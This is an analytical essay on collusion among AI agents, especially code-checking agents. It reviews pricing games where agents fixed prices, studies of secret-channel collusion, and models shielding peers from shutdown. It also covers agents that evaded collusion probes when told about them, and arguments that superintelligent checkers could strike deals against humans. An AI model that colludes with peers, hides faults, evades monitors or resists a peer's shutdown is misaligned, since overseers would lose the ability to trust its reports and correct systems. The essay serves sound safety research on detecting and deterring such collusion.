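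Meeting this condition makes a high price possible, but the sellers may not find one. Larger groups have more trouble settling on a price without talking. Similarity may help agents collude here, since copies of one model that pick the same branch name may well pick the same price.

The sellers also have to notice when one of them cheats. If each sees only its own sales, an empty order book might mean that a rival has undercut it or that nobody wanted to buy. With two sellers and a 20% chance of no demand in a given round, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If that chance is above 50%, the high price can't last. When sellers know who cheated, they can target their retaliation. In one European case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a single rival's ships.

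The same reasoning applies to two agents that review each other's code. Suppose each finds a fault in the other's work in every round, hiding a fault is again worth 100 to the agent that made it, and the company pays *R* for a report. If both keep quiet, each gets 100 a round. An agent that reports gets 100 + *R* once, but the other then starts reporting too, and after that each gets only *R* a round. Each agent does better by keeping quiet as long as *R* is below 100δ.

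With δ at 0.9, the company would have to pay more than 90 to get a fault reported when the agents trade favours, compared with 60 when the writing agent uses a side payment that loses 40% of its value. Favours therefore sustain collusion better than such payments, provided the agents expect to keep meeting. They work less well when faults are rare, because the agent that keeps quiet may wait a long time for the return favour. If each agent's work contains a fault in only one round out of twenty, a reward of just over 31 is enough to get a fault reported.

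### Agents that set prices

People worried about software colluding on prices before language-model agents existed. Nakamura and colleagues cite Dorner's 2021 review of the subject, a 2024 study of language models by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, and a 2025 study of agents in auctions. Laws that depend on finding an agreement are hard to apply to such cases, because the software may coordinate prices with no human involved.

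Anthropic ran a version of the pricing game in 2026 with three to eight agents. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which parts of the market each would cover. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

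Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication. It reports that the agents still colluded, using a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. This result is more worrying for anyone hoping to prevent collusion by monitoring agents' messages to each other.

It is also the less certain one. Identical sellers of the same product should charge the same price even under perfect competition, so a match at 10 would be competitive but a match at 15 would not. Anthropic's short account of the game does not give the prices. It also does not report whether the agents punished a seller that undercut them, which would help distinguish tacit collusion from several copies of a model making the same calculation. The agreements on minimum prices are much clearer evidence because the agents stated them openly.

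Adding sellers is unlikely to help much against patient agents. An agent that aims to maximise its total profit over a long game has a discount factor close to 1, which is above the threshold for sustaining collusion among eight sellers as well as among three. Agents told to maximise their own profit were arguably following their instructions when they avoided a price war, and two checkers told to maximise their own scores could reach a similar understanding without disobeying theirs.

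### Collusion inside a cooperative team

Checkers usually belong to one team with a common goal, so Nakamura and colleagues' experiments match their situation better than a market does. In the first of three tasks, agents representing hospital departments scheduled patients while another agent moved supplies. In the second, agents picked software jobs to suit their skills, and in the third they arranged meetings. The agents talked for several rounds and then made their choices. A formula for each task gave the team's score and showed how much each agent contributed.

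The main measure, "coalition advantage", is the average regret of the agents outside the suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it. An agent's regret is how much better it could have done by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. If two colluding agents could each have gained 2 more points, and the others 7 more on average, the coalition advantage is 5. Separately, GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and rated the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

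Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to misuse it, and compared the results with the same task without the channel. They repeated this with 19 models. In another version, they told the pair to maximise their combined reward:

| | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher for collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Secret channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
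| Secret channel and instructions to favour the pair | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when given a secret channel, but the count of 11 out of 19 is weak support for that. Any rise above zero counts, so if the channel had no effect, about half of the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so nearly one time in three. The effect of the instructions looks real, because a count of 15 or more would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred.

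The secret channel also let the pair communicate more. This can help two agents avoid choosing the same job, which raises their scores without any ill intent. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. The uninstructed pairs also did little harm to the team's overall result. Some of the unprompted collusion reported in the study may therefore be ordinary cooperation.

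The agents' messages were a poor guide to their actions. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in coalition advantage and the change in the message rating was slightly negative (−0.24 without instructions and −0.14 with them). With so few models, this is hard to distinguish from no relationship. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often made choices that didn't favour the pair, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked harmless.

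Writing style may explain part of the mismatch, since the rating could partly reflect how much a pair talked. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely, and its rating did not rise. Models with higher ratings, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote more and were more willing to coordinate. Whatever the cause, a company that reads only the messages will accuse some pairs that did not collude and miss some that did.

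Colluding well was fairly difficult. In the software task, the pair gained less from instructions that openly encouraged deception than from a plain instruction to maximise their joint reward. Claiming authority over the other agents or offering to trade favours sometimes backfired because both colluders went after the same attractive job, which raised their regret to more than two and a half times its usual level. Presenting a poor choice to the others as helpful advice worked more consistently.

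An agent's position also mattered. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies succeeded much more reliably than groups of departments alone. When such a group tried to damage the hospital's overall result, regret for the whole team rose to between 0.16 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 or less when it sought only its own advantage. In a refund team, the equivalent of the supplies agent would be the safety lead or the judge.

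These tasks end after a single decision, so no agent can punish another or return a favour later. The experiments therefore can't test the kind of tacit collusion in the pricing game. The researchers also knew which two agents to examine, whereas a company with seven checkers would have 21 pairs to consider, or 120 groups if larger ones are included.

### Agents that protect or help one another

None of the agents in the pricing game or the team tasks had the job of checking another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) provides a more direct test. It found that models assigned to evaluate another model often shielded it from being shut down, although nobody had asked them to.

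This is a failure of checking but hardly a bargain, because the model under evaluation offered nothing in return. In Tirole's terms, the checker stayed silent without a bribe. A reward for honest reports would then have to outweigh the checker's own reluctance to report, even where the agent being checked can offer no bribe. The checker shielded peers more strongly if they had cooperated in the past, which fits Tirole's warning about long relationships.

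*Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated the general pattern in five of the models. It also tested four models with a human colleague who might be fired, and they protected the human about as strongly. The behaviour is therefore not evidence of loyalty among machines. The models may simply be reluctant to cause serious harm to someone they have worked with. A review of the refund change has much lower stakes for the agent that wrote it, so the same models might well report the double payment without hesitation. They might hesitate more if a bad review would lead the company to retire that agent.

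The hack that METR investigated involved cooperation on a much larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the finding that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, working in separate environments, coordinated with one another without permission. These agents were not checkers. They had similar tasks and could help one another while giving up little themselves, whereas a red-team agent and an author have opposing jobs. A company therefore can't use the case to estimate how often its checkers would collude, but the case does show that running agents separately doesn't guarantee independent verdicts.

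According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. Nobody had given those agents a duty to report. The sepsis teams did better once one agent had such a duty, so an assigned checker might have reported what it saw. But a company shouldn't count on agents without that duty to expose collusion they notice in a swarm.

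## Rules, penalties and detection against collusion

A company that can't rely on its agents to expose collusion can still try to make collusion a bad bargain. Economists usually write the condition for this as

*p* · *S* ≥ *G*

where *G* is what an agent gains by colluding, *p* is the probability that the company catches it, and *S* is the penalty. If an agent gains 10 and the company catches one case in five, the penalty has to be at least 50. In the example of the double refund, hiding the fault was worth 100 to the agent that wrote it, so the same chance of detection would require a penalty of 500.

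The gain and the probability of being caught have to cover the same period. If an agent gains 10 in every round, and the company has a 20% chance of catching it at some point in five rounds, the agent stands to gain 50, so the penalty has to be 250.

False alarms raise the required penalty further. If the company also penalises honest agents with probability *f*, an agent that behaves well lowers its risk only from *p* to *f*, and the condition becomes

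(*p* − *f*) · *S* ≥ *G*

If a detector flags 20% of colluding agents (*p*) and 5% of honest ones (*f*), deterring collusion that gains an agent 10 requires a penalty of about 67, compared with 50 if no honest agents were flagged. Honest agents then lose more than 3 on average, even though they haven't colluded. If the detector flags both groups at the same rate, even a very large penalty won't deter collusion.

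### What an agent can lose

An agent usually owns nothing, and a language model in use doesn't learn from a penalty unless somebody retrains it or tells it about the penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists three penalties that a company can use instead of fines. The company can lower an agent's score in training, both for the collusive act and for the steps that led to it. It can remove capabilities, such as a private channel, shared memory or a tool. Or it can restrict the agent to low-value work, suspend it or ban it.

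In a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), simple learning programs set prices for competing platforms. The researchers penalised any platform that priced above the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. These programs adjusted to every reward they received, whereas a language model with fixed weights will respond only if it has information about the penalty and its training or instructions lead it to avoid it.

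Fines can work on agents told to maximise profit. They make less sense when one company owns all the agents, because the company would only be moving money between its own accounts. Suspending an agent penalises it, but also leaves the company with one fewer checker.

Copying is a bigger problem. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change a penalised model by 1% and enter it as a new agent with a clean record. The effective penalty is therefore never more than the cost of starting again. If a fresh copy costs 2, a nominal penalty of 50 amounts to only 2, and even certain detection would not deter collusion that gains 10.

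One solution is to attach the record to the operator, who can pay and can't easily take on a new identity. Within one company, the record could follow the model version, so that every copy loses access when one colludes. This approach is defensible if the copies tend to behave alike, but it punishes copies that did nothing wrong and could leave the company with no checkers.

### Measures from human institutions

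Sanctions are one of several measures that Idowu and colleagues adapt from markets and public contracts. Their survey is conceptual and does not test these measures together.

| Measure | Example among people | Version for agents | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion | Lower scores, fewer tools, suspension | A penalised agent can return as a new copy |
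| Leniency | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity or a reward for the first agent to report | False reports |
| Monitoring | Regulators screen electricity bids for odd patterns | Full logs, overseer agents, random audits | Similar agents can look coordinated |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Limited messages, delayed results, hidden identities | Honest cooperation suffers too |
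| Separate overseers | Outside monitors attend contract decisions | The team that trains the agents doesn't set the detection thresholds | An AI overseer may collude as well |
| Rotation | Agencies move their inspectors | New partners and model versions | A new copy may behave like the old one |

Leniency for agents that report their partners raises the chance that collusion is detected from inside the group. If monitoring catches 10% of collusion and the penalty is 50, the expected penalty is 5, so colluding for a gain of 10 is worthwhile. If each colluder also expects an 11% chance that its partner will report it, the total risk of detection rises to about 20% and the expected penalty to about 10, which cancels the gain.

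The reward for reporting could lead agents to take turns colluding and confessing, or to file false reports against rivals. An agent may also have learned to collude without representing its behavior as collusion, in which case the reward would not lead it to confess. Banerjee (2023) proposed an alternative to paying for confessions in markets, in which the platform promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price, but only if the other sellers then punish it. This makes undercutting safe, so sellers should compete from the start and the platform should never have to pay.

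A company could give its checkers similar protection. When a checker reports another agent's fault, a third agent could review the checker's work from then on, so that the reported agent can't retaliate.

Monitoring depends on what the company records. Idowu and colleagues propose logging messages and their recipients, actions, and everything agents read from or write to shared memory. An auditor could then rerun a review without the messages, or with a different partner, to check whether the agents colluded or shared a blind spot. Some audits should be random, since agents can learn what triggers the others. Statistical screening is a harder problem because it requires a baseline of normal behaviour, which nobody has for new kinds of agent work.

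Market design is meant to keep agents from agreeing or from enforcing an agreement. Delaying and combining results makes it harder for agents to see who broke a deal, and hiding identities makes it harder to punish whoever did. These measures can interfere with sanctions and leniency. Sanctions need lasting identities, so an overseer would have to know who the agents are even if they don't know one another. Leniency needs a reporting channel that stays open when the company restricts messages.

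The effect of rotation is easy to estimate in the earlier example of two agents that review each other's code, where hiding a fault is worth 100 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Let *q* be the chance of drawing the same partner again in any later round. To get a fault reported, the company has to pay more than

100 · *x* / (1 + *x*), where *x* = *q* · δ / (1 − δ)

With a fixed partner, *q* is 1 and the reward has to exceed 90. With a random choice among ten partners, *q* is 0.1 and a reward of about 47 is enough, because a betrayed partner rarely gets a chance to retaliate. This assumes that the partner can't warn anyone. If every agent retaliates on behalf of the others, the reward has to exceed 90 again.

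Separating overseers from operators protects these other measures, since a team that profits from the agents' output has a reason to set the detection thresholds too leniently. This separation doesn't fully solve the problem when the overseers are also agents, because someone then has to watch them. Idowu and colleagues propose keeping a shutdown switch under human control.

### A market with published penalties

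In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested sanctions and monitoring together in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, decided in every round how much to make of the same two products. The agents could not message each other, but they saw past prices and quantities and kept notes between rounds.

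The experiment builds on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can sell the same two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. The price of each product is 100 minus half of its total output. If each firm does the best it can given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, it produces 60 units, the price rises to 70 and it earns 1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about 356 more a round, at the customers' expense.

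Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the agents' written instructions prohibited them from coordinating, dividing the market or restricting output. The third added penalties, set out in advance in a public file called a governance graph.

The graph lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active. Evidence of collusion moves it to a warning, then to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally to suspension. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two clean rounds earn a credit that reduces a fine.

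Two programs, the Oracle and the Controller, enforce the graph. The Oracle checks public data for four signs of collusion. These are firms that change output together, firms whose outputs stay unusually similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialise. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. The Controller then applies the penalty. It can make only the moves in the published graph, and it records each one in a log that it can add to but not edit. Every round, each agent reads its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

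By Lin and colleagues' numbers, a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which would deter a firm from dividing the market if the chance of a fine each round were at least 56%. A 100% fine would deter it if the chance were at least 20%.

The researchers used three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each pair 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far one firm dominated each product and how far each firm specialised, compared with the competitive outcome:

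| | No rules | Written prohibition | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Penalties lowered the average tier in all six pairs. The written prohibition had no consistent effect. It lowered the average from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, which is a poor sign for anyone hoping to prevent collusion just by buying models from different companies. (Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and colleagues that did find less collusion among more varied agents.)

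The threat of punishment was not enough on its own. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average, so the firms usually had some time to collude first.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) give the theory behind the experiment in a companion paper whose main title is also *Institutional AI*. They argue that agents that behave well alone can drift into collusion as they interact, and that tests of single agents will miss this. They therefore propose changing the incentives in the agents' environment instead of relying on values instilled in training. It fits their argument that the written prohibition failed.

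### Beyond two firms and public prices

The main weakness of the experiment is that it measured success by market concentration and specialisation, the same two things the Oracle penalised. Firms could score well on both and still overcharge. On Lin and colleagues' numbers, if each firm made 30 units of each product, the price would again be 70. Each firm would earn 1,500, more than the competitive 1,444, but the collusion tier would be 0. The Oracle might detect that the two outputs were too similar, although small differences could hide that. Profits fell under the penalties, but partly because of the fines, so the fall doesn't prove that customers paid less.

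It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties. Every round, the firms received notices with an instruction to diversify and a report on their progress. The written prohibition also banned specialisation, but it never changed and included no feedback. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their market was narrow, and want tests with three or more firms and with agents that can talk to each other. Private prices would be a harder test, because the Oracle relied on complete and accurate public figures. If the chance of a fine fell from 56% to 20%, a 35% fine would no longer cover the gain from collusion, and the fine would have to rise to 100% to do so.

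Checkers are even harder to police, because a checker that hides the double refund produces no unusual quantity or price. A company could measure how often checkers hide faults by planting known ones in some of the code. If planted faults are as common as real ones and look the same, a checker that hides a fault has a 50% chance of hiding a planted one, so the penalty only needs to be twice the gain. This should work best against tacit collusion, because if the writing agent can tell the checker which faults to overlook, the checker can safely report the planted ones.

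### Charging agents for expected harm

A fixed threshold also invites agents to stay just below it. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a sliding scale instead. Their simulator, SWARM, gives each interaction a soft label, which is the estimated probability *b* that it was beneficial. The simulator first combines four signals into a score *v* between −1 and 1. Progress on the task has a weight of 0.4, while rework, rejections or misuse of tools, and the partner's engagement each have a weight of 0.2. Then

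*b* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*v*))

A score of 0.2 gives a 60% chance that the interaction was beneficial. A yes-or-no test would pass it without recording the 40% chance of harm. "Toxicity" is the average chance of harm among the interactions that agents accept. The score can't exceed 1, so even a perfect interaction counts as 12% likely to be harmful.

Soft labels, which rate work on a sliding scale, can catch a gradual decline. In one simulation, an agent cut its costs by 98% over 579 interactions while its work got worse. It kept passing the yes-or-no tests, but the soft labels showed the decline.

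Aiersilan and Savitt also found that strict rules can lower welfare without reducing toxicity. Their strict scenario had a 10% tax on transactions, audits of a quarter of interactions, and a freeze on any agent whose toxicity rose above 0.35. Total welfare, measured by the agents' payoffs, was 40% lower than without rules (108.5 compared with 181.4), and toxicity was 0.300 in both cases.

That comparison is less damning than it looks. The strict scenario also contained an extra opportunistic agent and an adversarial one, and it used different payoffs. Keeping toxicity level with worse agents may have been a success. The tests that changed one rule at a time are more informative:

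| Change within the strict scenario | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Tax raised from 0% to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136 to 72 |
| Audits raised from none to half of interactions | 0.299 to 0.300 | 112 to 107 |
| Freeze threshold lowered from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 to 0.300 | 147 to 109 |
| Freeze threshold lowered further to 0.20 | 0.300 to 0.335 | 109 to 38 |

Only the moderate freeze improved safety. But most of the agents followed fixed scripts and did not change their behaviour when a penalty became more likely. Audits can't deter such agents, so these simulations measure the rules' drawbacks but leave out much of the benefit they might have.

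The alternative is to charge agents for the harm they are likely to cause. If an interaction has a 30% chance of doing harm worth 2, the expected harm is 0.6, and each of the two agents pays a share of it. As Aiersilan and Savitt raised that share from 0% to 100%, welfare fell from 262 to −67 while toxicity stayed at 0.315. They conclude that charging in full makes the market unsustainable.

That conclusion reads too much into the result. Charging both agents for 100% of the harm counts it twice. When each is charged for half, the harm is counted once and welfare is still positive at 97. The starting welfare of 262 also left out the harm, so much of the "collapse" comes from counting harm that was already there. In a companion simulation, the system could become more selective about which interactions it accepted. With full charges, this cut toxicity by 34% and raised welfare by 137%, which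 suggests that the charge can help if some part of the system can respond to it.

The charge is only as accurate as the estimate of harm. Claude agents instructed to be safe scored slightly worse on toxicity than others because their cautious wording drew less cooperation, which counted against them in the simulator. A company using such a score would have charged them for being careful. Agents would also have a reason to make their work look safer, possibly by hiding faults.

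### Looking for collusion inside the models

These schemes all need a way to detect collusion, but agents can hide an agreement in ordinary text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) instead examined activations, the large sets of internal numbers a model produces as it writes. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones.

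The researchers trained the probe on committee votes in which two of four agents had secret instructions to push the wrong option. The probe gives each agent a score, and the researchers then combine the scores. One method takes the highest score, which suits cases where a single agent stands out. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 3.1, 2.7, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.6. This suits cases where a pair stands apart from the rest. No method was best on every task.

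In one test, an agent playing blackjack counted cards and used table talk to tell a partner when to bet more, in a code the two had invented beforehand. Although the probe had not been trained on blackjack, the best method for each of four models scored an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a random colluding game ranks above a random honest one, and guessing would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet, given the conversation and some training examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding games. In the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, project co-leader Carissa Cullen says that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not, when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

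The test used only 20 colluding and 20 honest games, too few to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 1%. The probes also detected collusion less reliably when nobody had instructed the agents to collude.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, noticed that every colluder in the earlier tests had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction with a note saying the agent had decided to refuse. In another set of discussions, the agents chose for themselves whether to collude.

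| Telling colluders from refusers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained in the earlier way | 0.46 |
| Probe that also trained on refusers | 1.00 |
| The same probe, with the instruction removed from the agents' context | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on free choices, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

The earlier kind of probe could not tell the two groups apart. The second could, but mostly by recognising the instruction or the note. The result in the last row is more encouraging because it suggests that the activations hold some trace of the decision itself. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version of that probe caught only 45% of attempts.

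A 45% detection rate would be quite useful for deterrence, since a penalty of about 23 would offset a gain of 10. But a detector that can't tell refusal from collusion is nearly useless as a deterrent. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt another published detector, and it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Refusing a collusive proposal would lower an agent's risk of being flagged by only three percentage points, so the penalty for the same gain would have to be about 333. Agents would also have a reason not to report a proposal, since doing so would draw attention to them.

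A detector can also seem more useful than it is if it is tested after the decision has been made. Once a committee has voted, checking whether anyone chose the colluders' option gives an AUROC of 0.990, but this is too late to affect the decision. Before the vote, no colluder argued publicly for that option in 57% of attempts, so a monitor that read only the discussion had little evidence to use.

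Probes could still help a company find an agent that an attacker has secretly instructed. They may also detect a goal that came from training. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents and gave them no instruction, one probe separated these agents from honest ones almost perfectly (0.995). But at the threshold set on earlier data, it flagged all the colluding groups and 21% to 28% of the honest ones, so a company would have to recalibrate it for each new setting.

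Agents can also adapt to monitoring. When the researchers told colluders about the monitor and asked them to evade it, its detection rate fell from 87% to 55%, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Agents trained to evade a probe might do so more successfully than agents that are only asked to. Probes also need access to a model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

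The biggest gap is in detecting collusion that nobody planned. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on published conversations in which agents had begun to collude without being instructed to. A simple count of words scored 0.89, because those agents discussed their plans openly. Both methods would probably miss two checkers that silently learn to go easy on each other.

### Sandbox economies and separated powers

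Some designs would build these measures into the whole environment. Tomašev and colleagues proposed controlled markets for a patchwork of agents, which they call sandbox economies. Such a market would be closed off from the human economy or connected to it only at controlled points, so that a cartel or a crash inside would do less damage outside. To support these measures, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe identities that agents can't forge, records that nobody can alter, and contracts that software can check.

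Lasting identities would make penalties harder to escape. An operator could also pay a deposit before its agent may trade, and lose it if the agent is caught colluding. With a gain of 10 and a 20% chance of detection, a deposit of 50 would be enough, even if the agent owned nothing. SWARM includes such deposits, but Aiersilan and Savitt did not test the effect of changing them. However, high deposits would keep out small operators, and markets with fewer sellers are easier to rig.

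*AgentCity* divides power among agents, software and people. It carries a different risk, which is that agents planning to collude could write rules that allow it. This is a good reason to have people set the standards for evaluating agents, as the design does.

The experiments tested only some of these measures. The Institutional AI study tested automatic enforcement of published rules in a two-firm market, but the researchers wrote the rules, and no agent tried to forge an identity or tamper with the log. SWARM tested taxes, audits, freezes and reputations that decay over time, mostly on agents that could not adapt. Neither study tested a barrier between the agents' market and the real economy, rules written by the agents, or appeals to a person.

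Appeals would be hard to provide at scale. The Controller issued about eight warnings, fines and suspensions in each game between two firms, so a thousand such games would produce about 8,000 decisions. If each review took twenty minutes, one person would need nearly seven working weeks to review even a tenth of them. The company would have to reserve appeals for the most serious penalties, such as a permanent ban, and leave the rest to software.

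## Whether opposition can hold among very capable agents

Researchers have tested penalties, audits and probes only on agents that people can still more or less follow. Nobody can yet test these on agents far more capable than their overseers, so the dispute about such agents rests mostly on argument. K. Eric Drexler thinks designers can keep them from colluding, while Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks they would end up acting as a single agent.

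### Conditions that a designer can choose

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, considers "oracles", systems that answer questions far better than people can. An oracle might lie to further some aim of its own, so the obvious precaution is to have other oracles check its answers. The usual objection is that they would all lie together. Drexler replies that collusion succeeds only under certain conditions, and that the designer controls most of them. The 2019 list has five, and a restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), includes a sixth about communication:

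| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents | More of them have to agree |
| A scheme that survives a defector | A scheme that one defector ruins | A single honest report is enough |
| Shared histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | The same deal suits fewer of them |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | Agents have trouble proposing a deal |
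| Repeated decisions that all can see | One-off decisions, mostly unseen | Nobody can return a favour or punish a betrayal |
| Common knowledge of the set-up | Agents that know only their own task | An agent can't tell whose silence it needs |

The first two conditions work together. Suppose a cover-up of the double refund succeeds only if every checker that could expose it keeps quiet, and each keeps quiet 90% of the time. If they decide independently, ten checkers all keep quiet 35% of the time, and fifty only 0.5% of the time. But if the checkers all decide alike on half of all occasions, fifty of them keep quiet 45% of the time. Correlation weakens checking in the same way when checkers miss faults by accident. Agents that never see the refund code don't count towards the fifty, because they have nothing to report.

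Drexler argues that designers would choose most of the conditions that make collusion harder anyway. To get good answers, they would ask several different systems for proposals and reward others for finding faults in those proposals. They would use fixed models that start each job with no memory of the last one, and give each system only the information its job requires. The 2025 version of the argument extends this to whole projects. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other competing systems, specialised agents carry out small steps, and separate systems monitor budgets and milestones. Drexler traces the idea to a conversation around 1990 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who urged him to publish it.

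He claims that some arrangements resist collusion, so one that fails does not refute the claim. This makes the claim easier to defend but less useful to a company, which needs to know whether its own arrangement resists collusion. Seven checkers that review one another's code every week and share a log of all verdicts would fail on at least three rows of the table.

### A bargain that people cannot join

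Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, imagines 20 superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people), each with a different goal. He thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Each party to a bargain needs to be able to tell whether the others will keep it, and the superintelligences could do this by reasoning about one another's code, which people could not do.

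In his example, one system designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits itself to give half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, whatever that checker's goal is. If the checker can verify this commitment, it does better by approving the design than by reporting it. In a simpler version, the designer hides in its design the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two systems. The checker can see what the code does, but people can't.

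This bypasses several of Drexler's conditions. In the pricing game, sellers needed repeated meetings because nobody could enforce a promise. A verified commitment works at the first meeting, so wiping the agents' memories or changing their partners would not prevent collusion. The agents may not need a private channel either, if the checker knows enough about the designer to predict its behavior.

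Agents with different aims can still benefit from colluding, unless their aims are exactly opposed. Suppose a designer and a checker could collude to get a prize worth 100 to either of them, while the people in charge offer the checker a reward worth 5 for exposing a bad design. If half the prize is worth 50 to each agent, both prefer to share it, whatever they want it for. They can't make such a deal if the checker loses exactly as much as the designer gains. Judged debate sets up this kind of contest in training, but an agent trained on its debate score may still come to want something else.

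The example also shows a limit of rewards for reporting. If the agents could take everything the company owns, the company can't match what they would gain by keeping quiet. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with a story in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A few children govern a city of sociopaths and pay from a treasure chest for reports of plots, which works only until the sociopaths can seize the chest.

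They expect the pressure to be greatest when people use AI systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. If that work succeeds, agents with other aims lose their last chance to get what they want. Agents reviewing a refund have nothing comparable at stake, so opposition could hold in ordinary work but fail in the few cases that matter most.

Drexler anticipated part of this argument. He notes that a system clever enough to infer that others like itself exist would also infer that unlike systems exist, some of them hostile judges, and would see that collusion was risky. That reply assumes that unlike systems can't strike a bargain, which Yudkowsky disputes, and Drexler's 2025 restatement doesn't discuss verified commitments. His request for an explicit argument is better justified. He quotes Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of judged debate, who wrote in 2015 that the case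 for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions". Christiano had been defending systems whose parts train for different objectives, the subject of Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives*. *AGI Ruin* states more of those assumptions than earlier versions of the argument did, but it sketches the bargain in a paragraph and does not derive it.

Christiano (2022) responds to the sketch in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects early powerful systems to be too messy for anyone to reason about their code, so they will have to judge one another by behaviour, much as people do. Yudkowsky himself says that human-level intelligences could not verify the staple maker's commitment. The two therefore disagree mainly about timing, which matters a great deal if people can use the earlier systems to prepare for the later ones.

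Christiano also argues that designers don't have to appeal to an agent's incentives. They can keep training until they find an agent that raises compelling objections to other agents' proposals. Yudkowsky is right only if agents want to cooperate and training fails to select ones that compete.

This is a good point, but Christiano weakens it elsewhere in the same post. He accepts that a capable agent with almost any motive might perform well in training to keep its influence. Such an agent could raise excellent objections while it thought it was in training and stop when a real opportunity came.

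### Copies, and schemers with one aim

Companies are likely to run many copies of a few models, and copies can collude more easily than systems with different goals. A scheming agent behaves well while it pursues a hidden aim. If that aim concerns the world, such as making paperclips, two copies have no reason to compete, because neither cares which of them makes the paperclips. They can cooperate without a bargain or a verified promise. Neither gains from a reward for informing on the other unless the reward leads to more paperclips than keeping quiet would.

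A second argument applies even to self-interested copies. If a copy knows that the other reasons exactly as it does, it may conclude that both will make the same choice. Betraying the other then means that both betray, so each does better by cooperating.

Current models don't reliably reason this way. In Anthropic's experiments, nearly identical agents betrayed one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and three copies with incompatible orders sabotaged one another's work. Copies can therefore oppose each other when their instructions give them separate goals. A hidden aim that training has put into all of them would still be a worry, because separate instructions would not remove it.

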